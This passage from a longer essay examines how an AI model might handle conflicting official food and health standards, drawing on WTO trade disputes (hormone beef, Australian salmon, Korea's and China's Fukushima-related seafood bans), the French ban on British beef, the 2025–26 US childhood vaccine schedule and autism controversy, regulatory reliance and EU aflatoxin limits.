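In their own appeals, filed in October 1997, the United States and Canada also asked the tribunal to rule that the ban lacked sufficient scientific evidence and restricted trade more than necessary. The tribunal declined because it had already found one violation. So nobody decided whether residue limits and inspections would have protected Europeans as well as a ban, though the answer may be the most useful thing for an exporter to know. The panel had observed that a ban does not necessarily protect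 health better than controlled use.

In 2008 Canada objected that a country's chosen level of protection should not affect whether the evidence was sufficient. It argued that Article 5.7 is a temporary safety valve for cases where nobody can assess the risk at all, and that otherwise a government that wants near-certainty could declare any body of evidence inadequate. This fear is reasonable, and the Appellate Body only partly addressed it. The Appellate Body refused to strictly separate the level of protection from the sufficiency of the evidence, but it also held that scientific controversy alone does not make evidence insufficient, and that a provisional measure commits a government to further research.

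The rulings did not open the European market to hormone-treated beef or settle the question for either side. The threat of duties probably helped bring about the quota deal, so the rulings had some effect, but ranchers gained access to Europe only by raising cattle without the hormones.

### What a model can say about the case

An AI model asked whether American beef is safe may well mention the WTO, whose rulings in the dispute are easy to misstate. In 1998 the Appellate Body found that the EU had not supplied an assessment to support its ban, but it did not rule that hormone-treated beef is safe. In 2008 it made no finding on the revised ban, so it is also wrong to say that the WTO accepted Europe's evidence. A model would do better to cite JECFA and the EU's scientific committee on the health question, and the WTO only on whether the EU had met its obligations to other governments.

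The case also doesn't supply a single standard for a model to apply. The tribunal asked whether Europe had justified its standard, and it would have accepted a stricter rule than Codex's with the right support. Another country could have passed the same test with a looser or stricter rule. Based on the 1998 ruling, a model could reasonably tell a user in Lyon that the EU had not shown, at that time, that residues in beef posed any risk, but not that Europe was wrong to want more protection than the United States has.

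## How can a legitimate standard be told from a pretext?

The right to choose a stricter standard is open to abuse, because a government that wants to keep out foreign goods or punish another country can call its ban a safety measure. A model that presents such a ban as one side of a scientific disagreement misleads the user, but so does one that dismisses an honest rule as protectionism. Officials rarely admit to a pretext, so the evidence has to come from the rule itself and from how the government arrived at it. WTO tribunals have dealt with this kind of evidence since the 1990s, and their rulings suggest four questions that a model could ask about a food rule:

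1. Do qualified scientists support it?
2. Does the government treat similar risks in a similar way?
3. Would a milder rule protect people as well?
4. If the rule is provisional, is the government looking for better evidence?

No tribunal has combined these questions into a single test of bad faith. A government can also break a treaty without a hidden motive, so a bad answer to one question is only a reason for suspicion.

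### Support from qualified scientists

A legitimate standard can rest on a minority scientific opinion. In its 1998 hormone ruling, the WTO Appellate Body wrote that responsible governments usually follow mainstream scientific opinion but may act in good faith on "a divergent opinion coming from qualified and respected sources". It was most willing to accept this where the danger seemed imminent and life-threatening. It found Dr Lucier's lone dissent insufficient in that case.

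Ten years later, the WTO Appellate Body explained how a panel should review a rule based on minority science. The panel identifies the science behind the rule and confirms that it comes from a qualified source. The science need not be the majority view, but it must have "the necessary scientific and methodological rigour to be considered reputable science". The panel then asks whether the government reasoned coherently from that science, and whether the conclusions are strong enough to warrant the rule.

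The panel in that dispute had instead surveyed its experts and sided with the majority or with whoever seemed to argue best. The Appellate Body rejected this approach, and testimony from one of the experts, Dr Cogliano, shows why it was right to. He explained that Europe assumed the hormone oestradiol had no safe threshold, while the United States and Canada assumed it had one, above the levels found in meat. He thought the evidence proved neither assumption. Siding with the majority of experts would have hidden the fact that both sides were using assumptions to fill the same gap in the data.

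To meet the standard, a government has to assess a risk that scientists can investigate, though it doesn't have to put a number on it. It can't rely on theoretical doubt, which remains about every substance because science never proves complete safety.

The EU's ban on titanium dioxide in food would probably count as a legitimate standard. Four later reviews disagreed with the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), but EFSA's panel was qualified, published its reasoning and explained which experiments it counted. A model shouldn't call the ban a pretext just because EFSA is outnumbered.

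### Similar treatment of similar risks

A government that really fears a hazard will usually guard against it wherever it occurs. Australia did not do this in the dispute that led to the WTO's *Australia – Measures Affecting Importation of Salmon* (1998). It had banned uncooked Canadian salmon since 1975 because, it said, the fish might carry diseases that would spread to Australian stocks. Yet it applied much lighter controls to live ornamental fish and to frozen herring used as bait, even though people eat salmon and anglers put bait straight into the water. The tribunal accepted that the bait and the ornamental fish posed at least as great a disease risk as the salmon.

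Australia also had no proper risk assessment for the ban. A draft government report in 1995 had recommended admitting the salmon under certain conditions, but the final report in 1996 recommended keeping the ban. Australia also had no comparably strict controls on moving salmon within the country. The tribunal concluded from these signs together that the ban was a disguised restriction on trade. The two governments later settled, and *Dispute Settlement* (2000), a letter to Canada's WTO ambassador, records terms on the form in which imported salmon could leave quarantine.

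Inconsistency alone is much weaker evidence of a pretext. The Appellate Body observed in the hormone case that governments set levels of protection one at a time, as problems arise, so nobody should expect perfect consistency. It called an arbitrary difference in those levels a "warning" signal. Europe had banned hormones in cattle while letting farmers give pigs carbadox, a growth promoter suspected of causing cancer. The Appellate Body found no good justification for the difference but did not conclude that the hormone ban was a disguised trade barrier.

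A government can also fix an inconsistency by tightening the looser rule. The salmon ruling did not decide whether Australia should have admitted the salmon or restricted the bait.

### Proportion and provisional rules

Article 5.6 of the SPS Agreement forbids rules that restrict trade more than necessary. To prove a violation, the complaining country must identify a feasible alternative that restricts trade significantly less and still achieves the level of protection the importing country has chosen. The complainant can't substitute a level it considers more sensible. In the salmon case, the Appellate Body accepted that a country may even aim for zero risk.

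This could let a government describe its aim so that only a ban would achieve it. In the WTO's *Korea – Import Bans, and Testing and Certification Requirements for Radionuclides* (2019), the Appellate Body described some safeguards against this. A government must define its level of protection precisely enough for a panel to compare alternatives with it. A panel should give the government's account more weight if it stated the level before adopting the rule and has described it consistently since. The panel can also infer the level from the rules the government actually applies. A model can likewise look for what a government said it wanted before anyone challenged its rule.

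Under Article 5.7, a government with a provisional rule must keep looking for evidence, so its later conduct helps show whether the rule is a pretext. If the government ignores reassuring data for years, caution becomes a less convincing explanation for the rule.

### Korea's restrictions after Fukushima

In March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami caused meltdowns at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, which released radioactive caesium and other substances into the air and sea. South Korea required extra tests on Japanese food that year and banned cod and pollock from certain prefectures in 2012. In September 2013 it banned all fishery products from eight prefectures and extended the extra tests to other Japanese fish and livestock products. Korea argued that the plant was still releasing radioactive material and that information about it was incomplete.

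Japan complained to the WTO and proposed that Korea instead test fish for caesium and reject anything above 100 becquerels (radioactive decays per second) per kilogram. This was already Korea's limit for food, and it is one-tenth of the Codex level. Someone who ate a kilogram of fish a week at that limit would receive about 0.07 millisieverts a year from the caesium, if all of it were caesium-137. Korea's limit for exposure to man-made radioactive substances was 1 millisievert a year.

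In 2018 the panel largely agreed with Japan. It accepted that Korea's 2011 and 2012 restrictions were reasonable when adopted, because data were scarce and Japan itself considered some of the fish unfit for sale. But the panel thought that by 2013 the measurements were good enough to show that caesium testing would work. Even a person who ate only Japanese food would receive less than 1 millisievert a year, and Japanese products had made up just 0.37% of the Korean food market before the accident.

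Korea won most of its appeal in April 2019. It had described its level of protection in three parts: radioactivity no higher than in the ordinary environment, exposure as low as reasonably achievable, and a dose below 1 millisievert a year. The panel accepted this description but checked Japan's alternative mainly against the dose limit. The Appellate Body held that the panel should have applied all three parts or explained why some didn't count.

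The WTO's Appellate Body also overturned the panel's finding of discrimination. According to SeafoodSource's *WTO appellate body upholds Korean restrictions on Japanese food imports*, the panel erred by considering only contamination in the food and not the conditions in the territory that could contaminate it. A government may take into account that a fish came from waters near a wrecked reactor, even if it gives the same test result as a fish from elsewhere.

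The Appellate Body reversed the panel's reasoning without deciding whether Korea's restrictions were necessary, and it expressed no view on the panel's findings about contamination. Public accounts of the ruling went further. CGTN's *South Korea WTO appeal succeeds in Japanese Fukushima food dispute* reported a ruling that Korea's measures "were not overly restrictive". Japan's foreign minister, Taro Kono, claimed that the Appellate Body had recognised Japanese food as scientifically safe, according to FoodNavigator-Asia's *'Meaningless restrictions'* (2019). Brewster and Fischer, a law professor and an economist, write more accurately that Korea's victory "was based on procedure". A model that summarised the news coverage could easily repeat either side's version.

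Korea's result on the four questions is mixed. The hazard was real and the early restrictions were sensible. But the panel found that Korea did not run the extra border tests on products from countries where laboratories had measured higher radioactivity than in Japanese food. The panel also had no evidence that Korea had aimed for exposure "as low as reasonably achievable" before the case began. In Korea's favor, the damaged plant remained a possible source of new contamination. The restrictions look more like a precaution that Korea kept after much of the evidence for it was gone than like a pretext. A model could describe them that way while explaining that the WTO never settled whether Korea needed them.

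### China's bans

On 24 August 2023, Japan began releasing water from the Fukushima plant into the sea. The plant's operator filters out most radioactive substances, but the filters can't remove tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, so the operator dilutes the water before release. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a UN body, had reviewed the plan and concluded in July 2023 that it was consistent with international safety standards and would have a negligible radiological impact on people and the environment. The agency also said it neither recommended nor endorsed Japan's decision.

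People's Daily Online's *Japan begins 25th release of Fukushima nuclear-contaminated wastewater into ocean* (2026) reports that the release begun in October 2026 involves about 7,800 tonnes of water containing 1.4 trillion becquerels of tritium. That is roughly 180,000 becquerels per litre before dilution. The operator's limit after dilution is 1,500 becquerels per litre, compared with the WHO drinking-water guideline of 10,000.

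China suspended imports of all Japanese seafood on the day the releases began, citing the risk of radioactive contamination. Chinese officials argued that the IAEA's review was too narrow and that nobody could be sure the filters would work reliably for decades. These were reasonable concerns, and under the 2019 ruling China could also point to conditions at the plant even if the fish tested clean.

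The scope of the ban was harder to defend. It covered fish from every part of Japan, however far from Fukushima, while Chinese boats kept fishing in the North Pacific, where Japanese boats also fish. Chinese nuclear plants also release tritium, and some release more each year than Fukushima does. China answered that water which had touched melted fuel was different, which is true of the untreated water and makes the filtering important. Three weeks before the ban, the EU had lifted its last Fukushima restrictions on Japanese food after looking at much the same evidence.

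In June 2025 China reopened its market to seafood from 37 of Japan's 47 prefectures, on condition that shipments came with certificates, including one for radiation tests. Its customs authority said that international monitoring and tests of China's own samples had found nothing abnormal. A provisional measure should be relaxed after findings like these, although better relations with Japan may also have contributed to China's decision.

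On 7 November 2025, Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, told parliament that an attack on Taiwan could justify a Japanese military response. Within two weeks, China again halted the reopened seafood trade. *Few signs of thaw in Japan-China relations* (Johnson and Yoshida, 2026) lists the renewed ban among Beijing's actions in the dispute, alongside limits on rare-earth exports and warnings to tourists. Mao Ning, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, gave a technical reason, that Japan had not supplied promised documents. But she also said that, given public anger over Takaichi's remarks, Japanese seafood would have no market in China anyway.

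The renewed ban does badly on the four questions. China announced no new finding of contamination, and months earlier it had accepted testing and certificates as sufficient. Missing paperwork could justify delaying shipments, but given the timing, it probably doesn't explain why China stopped the whole trade. Retaliation seems the better explanation, though outsiders can't check which documents Japan owed.

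A year later the ban was still in place. Jiji Press's *1 Year On, China Maintains Hard-Line Stance against Japan* (2026) reports that Beijing was refusing government talks despite some signs of softening. Global Times' *Japan still going in circles, failing to correct mistakes* (2026) quotes a foreign ministry spokesperson blaming the state of relations entirely on Japan because of the Taiwan remarks. In late November, the IAEA published new results for seafood landed near Fukushima in February, using samples that Chinese, South Korean and Russian representatives had helped choose. The results were consistent with the agency's 2023 conclusions, according to AiSeek's news summary *IAEA Publishes Additional Monitoring Results for ALPS-Treated Water in February 2026* (2026).

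If someone in Shanghai asks about Japanese scallops, a model should tell her that importers must obey China's ban and that monitoring has not found dangerous contamination. It can add that China cites missing documents and that it reimposed the ban during a dispute over Taiwan, and let her judge the motive herself.

The model also has to choose what to call the water. Chinese state media call it "nuclear-contaminated wastewater", while Japan calls it "treated water". "Filtered and diluted water that still contains tritium" is longer, but neither government could fairly call it false.

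### Should a company's model judge governments?

The main objection is that a private company has no right to decide which governments act in good faith. Nobody elected it, and the government it criticises can't appeal. If an American company's model describes a Chinese ban as a possible pretext, the company will look partisan even when the doubt is justified. The model may also be partisan, since it learned from text in which some countries' views are far more common than others'.

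One reply is that a model still makes a judgement when it only repeats official claims. Japan maintains that its seafood is safe, while China justified its 2023 ban on it by citing the danger of contamination. A model that repeats the local claim to each user defers to whichever government the user lives under. If it reports both claims as equally well supported, it makes a judgement about the evidence, and in this case a poor one.

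Another reply is that checking a government's procedure is easier than settling the science. The Appellate Body drew this distinction in 2008, when it told panels to ask whether a risk assessment has coherent reasoning and respectable evidence behind it, not whether it is correct. Without knowing what level of tritium is safe, a model can often check whether a government published an assessment, whether it restricted similar products, and how it responded to new data.

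The second reply is good but incomplete, because someone still has to decide which scientists are respectable and which risks are similar. The Korean case shows that this is hard even for a panel with expert advisers and written arguments from both governments. The panel's errors were serious enough for the Appellate Body to reverse its main findings, and a model answers in seconds without arguments from either government.

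That is a reason to limit what the model does with its conclusion. It should still report the law in force and describe the evidence about motive, without declaring the standard legitimate or a pretext. It should ask the same questions about every government, including that of its developer's home country. Developers could test this by switching the countries' names in a set of facts and checking whether the model's answer changes.

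The timing of the Chinese ban bears on whether the fish is dangerous, so a model should mention it, even though a company might prefer to leave motive out altogether to protect its business in countries that dislike criticism. Without the timing, a user could reasonably assume that inspectors had found something in November 2025.

### Where the test gives no clear answer

Governments have mixed motives for many rules. A government may sincerely worry about a food and also be glad that a ban helps its farmers. The four questions can show that a rule has enough support without the second motive, but they can't show which motive mattered more to the people who wrote it.

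Missing documents also make it hard to tell whether a standard is legitimate. China's ractopamine ban applies to Chinese farmers as well as foreign ones, which is evidence against protectionism. But China reportedly hasn't finished the risk assessment it promised, so nobody can check how likely farmers are to misuse the drug. China hasn't shown that the ban is legitimate, though it may well be.

The test also works poorly on assurances that a food is safe. Exporting governments have their own reasons to play down a risk. Japan, for example, wants to sell its fish, just as China had a dispute to pursue. WTO cases offer little guidance because they concern restrictions. A model can still check whether qualified scientists outside the exporting country agree, so the involvement of Chinese and South Korean representatives in the IAEA's sampling is valuable.

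A government's motive also doesn't determine whether the food is safe. A ban imposed in anger may happen to cover a contaminated product, and people can object to a policy without fearing the food. Japan's national fisheries federation still opposes the water releases, as Xinhua's *Opposition remains on 3rd anniversary of Japan's ocean discharge of nuclear wastewater* (2026) reports, but its head also complains about foreign restrictions on Japanese seafood. A model that cited the federation's opposition as evidence that the fish is unsafe would misrepresent the federation.

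Finally, the test assumes that each country has one official position, which is no longer true of vaccine guidance in the United States.

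## What if a country's own health authorities contradict each other?

A model cannot follow a country's standard when two of the country's official bodies give the same people opposite advice about the same product. Shoppers in Paris faced this over British beef in 1999, and American parents have faced it over childhood vaccines since late 2025.

### British beef in France

The EU banned exports of British beef in March 1996, after the British government announced that BSE, or mad cow disease, had probably caused a fatal brain disease in people. It allowed exports to resume on 1 August 1999, but only of boneless beef from cattle aged 6 to 30 months and born after Britain had stopped farmers using the meat-and-bone meal that spread BSE.

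France had just set up a food safety agency, AFSSA, and asked it for advice. On 30 September its experts answered that they could not consider the risk fully under control. More cattle than expected had fallen ill despite being born after the earlier feed controls, so the disease might also be spreading another way. Infected animals could also look healthy for years, and no test could reliably detect them. The French government kept its ban.

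The EU's Scientific Steering Committee considered these points in October and unanimously found no reason to change the rules. Its members thought cases were falling roughly as predicted. They judged the exported beef about as safe as beef from elsewhere in the EU, because the scheme admitted only young animals and excluded the riskiest tissues. In December AFSSA still considered the risk plausible but could not quantify it.

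AFSSA's experts and the EU committee were partly answering different questions. The experts considered whether the risk was fully controlled, while the committee compared it with the risk from other European beef. Both could have been right, since French herds had BSE too.

The European Commission took France to the European Court of Justice, which ruled on 13 December 2001 that France had broken EU law by refusing British beef correctly labelled under the scheme. The court was enforcing a decision that bound France and did not rule on which scientists were right. France lifted its ban in October 2002, after the Commission asked the court to impose daily fines.

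For most of those three years, "the French standard" could have meant AFSSA's advice, the EU decision that bound France, or the ban that French officials enforced. A British exporter needed to know about the EU decision and the ban, while a shopper worried about her health needed the reasons behind the scientific opinions, which she couldn't get from the ban or the court ruling.

### The CDC's page on autism

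On 19 November 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency, rewrote its web page on vaccines and autism. For years it had told parents there that studies showed no link. It now wrote that "vaccines do not cause autism" was "not an evidence-based claim", because studies had not ruled out that infant vaccines cause autism. The American Academy of Pediatrics (AAP), the main professional body for US pediatricians, continued to say that vaccines do not cause autism.

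The CDC's best argument was that most of the large studies looked at the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine or at thimerosal, a mercury-based preservative. Fewer studies have looked directly at other infant vaccines. In 2012 the Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government, found too little evidence to accept or reject a link between autism and the combined vaccine for diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough.

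Science can't prove complete safety, so a study can only show how large an effect it could have missed. In 2019, Danish researchers led by Anders Hviid reported on 657,461 children, 6,517 of whom were diagnosed with autism. Children who had received the MMR vaccine were 0.93 times as likely to be diagnosed as children who had not, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.85 to 1.02. Even the top of that range would mean only about two extra diagnoses per 10,000 children.

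A 2025 study by another Danish team used records of about 1.2 million children to examine aluminium, an ingredient in several infant vaccines. Children who had received more aluminium by age two were no more likely to develop autism than those who had received less. Few children had received no aluminium, so the study mainly compares larger doses with smaller ones. It still covers much of the gap the CDC pointed to, since an effect of aluminium should grow with the dose.

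A model should therefore tell a parent that the evidence against a link is strong, and strongest for MMR. Anthropic's rule that confidence should match the evidence, even when official bodies disagree, leads to the same answer. If the parent has seen the CDC page, the model can explain that "not ruled out" is true of almost any suspected harm and does not mean researchers have found a link.

### Four lists of vaccines

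The childhood vaccine schedule depends partly on facts, such as how many children a disease puts in hospital, and partly on a judgment about how much illness justifies another injection for every child.

On 5 January 2026 the CDC's acting director, Jim O'Neill, cut the number of vaccinations recommended for all children from 17 to 11, according to the court ruling *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (Murphy, 2026). He moved the others, including those for hepatitis A and B, rotavirus, influenza and meningococcal disease, to recommendations for high-risk groups or to "shared clinical decision-making". Under shared decision-making, the doctor and family decide case by case, whereas the default for a routine vaccine is to give it unless there is a medical reason not to.

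Families could still get the vaccines through insurance or the federal program for children without adequate coverage, according to *Issues a Preliminary Injunction*, from Arizona's public health association. The association objected because routine recommendations make vaccination normal and prompt doctors to offer it. At least 28 states departed from the federal list. The AAP kept its own list, which still recommends protection against 18 diseases, according to epocrates, a reference service for doctors.

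President Donald Trump endorsed nearly the same cuts in an executive order on 10 August. To explain them, the White House's *Delivering Gold Standard Childhood Vaccine Recommendations for Americans* (2026) cites a federal assessment that found the United States recommended more childhood vaccines than any peer country, and more than twice as many doses as some European ones. It also says that most peers kept vaccination rates high through trust and education instead of mandates. The order adds parental choice and religious liberty as aims in their own right.

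*What Trump's Executive Order Could Mean for Childhood Vaccines* (Mosbergen, 2026) reports that Andrew Racine, the AAP's president, called the order dangerous at a time when US measles cases were at a 35-year high, and said there was "no new evidence to justify significant changes". Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. had already attacked the AAP's motives, calling its 2025 list "corporate-friendly". A professional body can have interests of its own, but Kennedy's charge doesn't explain what had changed in the science, since the schedule the AAP was defending was close to the one the CDC had published a year earlier.

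The order's text doesn't mention autism, but the headline of CBS News' *Watch Live* described Trump as "citing autism" when he signed it. That makes the schedule harder to treat as purely a choice of values. A government may decide that preventing some hospital stays isn't worth another routine injection, but if it counts autism among the injection's harms, it is relying on a factual claim that the evidence contradicts.

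### What the courts decided

The AAP and other medical groups added the January cuts to their existing lawsuit over earlier changes. On 16 March Judge Brian Murphy of the federal court in Massachusetts suspended the cuts while the case continued. He thought they were probably unlawful because O'Neill had bypassed the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP), the expert panel whose role in the schedule Congress had written into law. He did not assess whether 17 vaccines are better for children than 11.

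Kennedy had dismissed all 17 members of ACIP in June 2025 and chosen replacements. Murphy reviewed the new members' qualifications one by one and suspended 13 of 15 appointments, according to the government's *Defendants Motion to Expedite Appeal* (2026). He also suspended votes by the new panel, including one in December 2025 to stop recommending a hepatitis B dose at birth for every baby whose mother tests negative.

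Raymond (2026) reports in *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments* that the government appealed only the part of the order about the appointments. At the hearing on 6 October, its lawyer argued that the order had left ACIP unable to meet, because a court might block any new member too. Chief Judge David Barron said Murphy had not explained why the law allowed him to block the appointees. The government could therefore win its appeal, but the January cuts would stay suspended.

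| List | Diseases covered for all children | Status |
|---|---|---|
| CDC schedule as of July 2025 | 16 | In force |
| CDC schedule of January 2026 | 11 | Suspended since 16 March 2026 |
| Trump's order of August 2026 | 11 | Tells agencies what to pursue, but doesn't change the schedule |
| AAP schedule for 2026 | 18 | Professional advice |

The totals vary slightly depending on whether people count RSV, a lung infection, and COVID-19. The injection that protects babies against RSV is an antibody, not strictly a vaccine. For COVID-19, the CDC schedule in force leaves the decision to vaccinate healthy children to families and doctors, while the AAP recommends the vaccine for all children aged 6 to 23 months.

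The 2025 federal schedule is sound for now, but it will gradually go out of date if ACIP, the panel that should revise it, can't meet. ACIP has not met since the March ruling, and Stobbe (2026), in *CDC vaccine policy recommendations grind to a halt under Health Secretary Kennedy*, describes a process that has stopped producing decisions.

More changes may come. In August the health department asked for public comment on how it categorises vaccines, according to Mogensen's *Trump administration quietly signals possible changes coming to childhood vaccine schedule*. Law360's *State Coalition Can Pursue Challenge To HHS Vax Overhaul* reports that a separate challenge by a coalition of states is going ahead in California.

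### Can the United States borrow Denmark's schedule?

Denmark's program covers ten diseases, and the American list of 11 is the Danish one plus chickenpox. Denmark is a rich country with healthy children, so its experience is at least evidence that a country can do well without vaccinating everyone against the diseases its program leaves out.

Whether Denmark's vaccine list would work in America depends on local conditions, just as the safety of leaving eggs on the counter depends on how the farm treated them. A Danish official doubts that it would, according to Techdirt, a technology blog hostile to the change. The official's reasons are that Danes have free healthcare and largely trust public institutions, and that the diseases they don't vaccinate against cause fewer serious outcomes in Denmark.

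About nine in ten babies infected with hepatitis B at birth develop a lasting infection, which can lead to liver cancer decades later. Denmark tests nearly all pregnant women and vaccinates the babies of those who carry the virus. This works if the health system reaches almost every mother and follows up on every positive result. In the United States, more women get little or no care during pregnancy. The country also tried vaccinating mainly high-risk groups, but gave that up in 1991 because thousands of children a year were still catching the virus, many from someone other than their mother.

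Whether to vaccinate against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea, is also a question of values. Before the United States introduced its current vaccines in 2006, the virus put 55,000 to 70,000 young American children in hospital each year and killed between 20 and 60. Treatment mostly means replacing fluids in time, so a country where every family can easily reach a free hospital can expect few deaths. It might reasonably accept the hospital stays rather than vaccinate every child. An American family without insurance faces a different choice because it can't count on free hospital care.

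The government's method of comparing countries also favoured a short list. It looked for vaccines that all peer countries recommend, so one country could remove a vaccine from the consensus by omitting it, even for a local reason. O'Neill said he had relied on discussions with officials from Japan, Germany and Denmark. Japan and Germany both routinely vaccinate infants against hepatitis B and rotavirus.

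The government's argument about trust is harder to dismiss. If a shorter list persuaded hesitant parents to accept the measles vaccine, it might prevent more illness than it caused. But Danes may accept their schedule because they already trust the authorities behind it, in which case copying the schedule wouldn't create the same trust. The government could have tried a shorter list in a few willing states and measured vaccination rates before changing the national schedule.

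Hviid's study also used Danish children, but its result applies to other countries much more easily than the schedule does. Whether MMR causes autism depends on what the vaccine does in a child's body, which has little to do with how a country funds its hospitals.

### What to tell an American parent

Suppose a woman in Ohio who is about to give birth asks a model whether vaccines cause autism and which ones her baby needs.

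If the developer had made the CDC the model's single default regulator, the model's answer on autism would have reversed in November 2025 without any comparable change in the evidence. Its list of routine vaccines would have shrunk in January 2026 and grown back in March. Choosing the AAP instead would have made the answers steadier and, on autism, better supported. But the AAP is not a regulator, and she can't learn from its list what her state's schools will require.

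Localization works well for the school question, because states set those requirements. For medical advice, a localized model has to use either the state's list or the federal one, and families on either side of a state line could get different answers about babies who face almost the same risks. KFF's *The White House Takes Another Shot at Changing U.S. Childhood Vaccine Recommendations* (2026), from a health policy research group, finds that states are increasingly separating their policies from federal advice, so this problem is growing. Localization does not help with the autism question.

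Presenting the disagreement works for the vaccine schedule if the model starts with what the lists share. All four recommend the same 11 vaccines for every child, including measles, polio and whooping cough. The model can then name the disputed vaccines and explain that the federal schedule in force still recommends most of them, but that the government wants families and doctors to decide on those. The model could fairly add that the longer lists are better supported for American conditions, because officials made the cuts without the usual expert review and relied partly on the example of a country with a very different health system.

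Her most urgent decision is about the hepatitis B vaccine, since hospitals normally give the first dose within 24 hours of birth. The model should tell her, without a long account of the lawsuit, that the schedule in force recommends the dose for her baby even if she tests negative, and that it matters most if she carries the virus or doesn't know whether she does. The model should also warn her not to wait for separate measles, mumps and rubella injections. Trump's order favours them only "once such products are domestically available", and until then a child whose parents wait has no protection against measles.

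The same policy would mislead her about autism if the model only reported that the CDC and the AAP disagree, because she could easily conclude that the evidence is evenly balanced. The model should answer the factual question first, then mention the CDC's position and explain why it doesn't change the answer.

If ACIP lawfully adopts the shorter list, a model should report it as the national standard, because a government may choose how much illness its country accepts. The model should still tell parents what the omitted vaccines prevent. Winning an election does not give a government the authority to decide whether a vaccine causes autism.

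### No tests yet

Nobody appears to have published a test of how chatbots answered questions about autism or the schedule after these changes. A model whose training data ended in February 2026 could present the suspended list as current, and one whose data ended a year earlier would not know that the CDC had changed its page. Web search could correct the first error but introduce another if the model found the rewritten CDC page and trusted it because of the agency's name. Garg and Fetzer found informally that models do well on short claims attributed to one source, such as "The CDC says", which is more worrying now that the CDC and the research disagree.

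A useful test would give each model the same questions with search on and off. Answers about autism should be scored against the research, and answers about the vaccine schedule against the schedule in force that day. The test should also include questions from parents who name their state, and from parents who quote the CDC page and ask whether it is right.

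## What happens when everyone is held to one regulator's standard?

A developer that wants its model to default to one regulator's standard has to choose the regulator. It could use the agency of its home country, the agency with the best reputation, or whichever agency is strictest about each product. With any of these, the model doesn't need to work out where a user lives.

### Choosing the regulator

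The developer's home regulator is the most practical choice. An American developer's staff know the FDA's standards, and its model has learned them too. In the radiology study, models followed a named American guideline far more reliably than one from elsewhere. A user in Nairobi may be better off with a correct FDA limit, labelled as American, than with a misstated Kenyan one. Testing against one standard is also much less work. A developer with 500 test questions about food would have to check 500 answers under one standard, but 95,000 under 190 national standards.

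But a company's address has nothing to do with food safety. By the same rule, a Chinese developer's model would tell someone in Chicago that her pork chop is unacceptable because China bans ractopamine. An American company that objected to this would struggle to justify its own default. (Models already lean towards American standards, but nobody seems to have chosen that as a policy.)

Choosing the most trusted regulator avoids this problem and would help people whose own agency employs few toxicologists. However, an agency can keep its reputation after its advice gets worse. The CDC was among the world's most respected health agencies when it rewrote its page on autism. Reputation also can't settle a dispute between two respected bodies, such as the one between EFSA and JECFA over titanium dioxide.

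The case for following the strictest regulator rests on Rudner's point that some mistakes do more harm than others, since giving up white icing unnecessarily does very little harm. It also means the model would never tell a user that a food is safe when her own government says it isn't. This argument is reasonable for additives and residues in a rich country.

Following the strictest rule works less well elsewhere, because rules often can't be ranked by strictness. American rules require eggs to be washed, while European rules largely forbid it. A short vaccine schedule is stricter about side effects but laxer about disease. The policy would also adopt rules that have little to do with consumers' health. The strictest rule on Japanese scallops is the ban that China reimposed during a dispute over Taiwan, and the strictest rule on milk from hormone-treated cows mainly protects the cows. Combining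 the world's strictest rules would create a standard that no government has chosen for its own people.

### How regulators borrow from each other

Many regulators already use other agencies' work, a practice called reliance. Sillo (2024), in slides for WHO, defines it as an authority in one jurisdiction giving "significant weight" to assessments from elsewhere. WHO's *Good reliance practices in the regulation of medical products* (2021) recommends it as a general principle. A small agency that doesn't repeat a foreign review can assign its staff to work that nobody abroad can do, such as monitoring side effects, checking products on the market and overseeing local factories. ICMRA, a coalition of national agencies, adds in its *Statement from Global Medicines Regulators on the Value of Regulatory Reliance* that patients can get good medicines sooner.

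This is the best practical evidence for a shared standard, but it supports using another regulator's assessment more than adopting its decision. Under WHO's principles, an agency that relies on another's work remains responsible for its own decision. A draft guide to reliance by IMDRF (2025), a forum of medical device regulators, is likewise meant for each jurisdiction to adapt. Singapore has a shortened review for medicines that at least two of its five reference agencies have approved, so one agency's mistake isn't enough to get a drug approved this way.

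Food safety assessments also transfer less well between countries than assessments of medicines. A tablet contains the same dose in Singapore and Stockholm, but diets differ. China pointed this out when Codex set ractopamine limits without considering lung, which people in China eat. When a user's country has no assessment of its own, a model could do as a careful regulator does and use one from JECFA or the FDA. It could name the source and check whether the assessment's assumptions fit the user.

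### Aflatoxin and the cost of a strict limit

Aflatoxins are poisons that moulds produce on groundnuts, maize and other crops, especially in warm, damp conditions, and they can cause liver cancer. Regulators agree that they are dangerous but set different limits. In 2002 the EU replaced its members' various limits with a single, tighter one.

Otsuki, Wilson and Sewadeh (2001), in *Saving two in a billion*, tried to estimate the cost to Africa in advance. They used a gravity model, which predicts trade between two countries from factors such as their incomes and the distance between them, and added each European country's aflatoxin limit. Their data covered 15 European and 9 African countries from 1989 to 1998. Because the European limits differed, they could estimate how much less African food a country bought when its limit was tighter and other factors were equal.

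They then compared two scenarios, one in which all 15 countries adopted the new EU limit and one in which they all adopted an international standard. Under the EU limit, African exports of cereals, dried fruit and nuts to Europe would be 64% lower than under the international standard, a difference of about US$670 million. The stricter limit would prevent about 1.4 deaths per billion people a year, or about one death every two years in the EU, which then had roughly 375 million people.

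These figures were a forecast, though people often quote them as a record of what happened. The forecast assumed that some European countries bought less African food because of their tight limits, but those countries may have differed in other ways that the model did not account for. The US$670 million is the value of the lost sales, so it overstates the loss to farmers if they could sell some of the crop elsewhere.

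Xiong and Beghin (2012), in *Does European aflatoxin regulation hurt groundnut exporters from Africa?*, examined exports after the limit had changed. Using several statistical methods, they found no evidence that it had significantly reduced African exports of groundnut products. African farmers' output seemed to matter more than access to the European market.

The two studies don't fully contradict each other. Xiong and Beghin looked only at groundnuts, while the 64% estimate also covers cereals and dried fruit. Exporters who couldn't meet the older national limits may have left the European market before 2002, leaving little trade for the new limit to reduce. Trade data are also noisy, so Xiong and Beghin could have missed a real effect. Still, their study deserves more weight for groundnuts because it used data from after the limit changed.

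The costs may also fall unevenly. In a dissertation on peanuts, Agyekum simulated the market, treating the expense of meeting the EU limit as an import tax. In the simulation, tightening the limit reduced prices and sales for the United States and other exporters but raised both for China. If that is right, a strict standard can favour the exporters that can most easily meet it.

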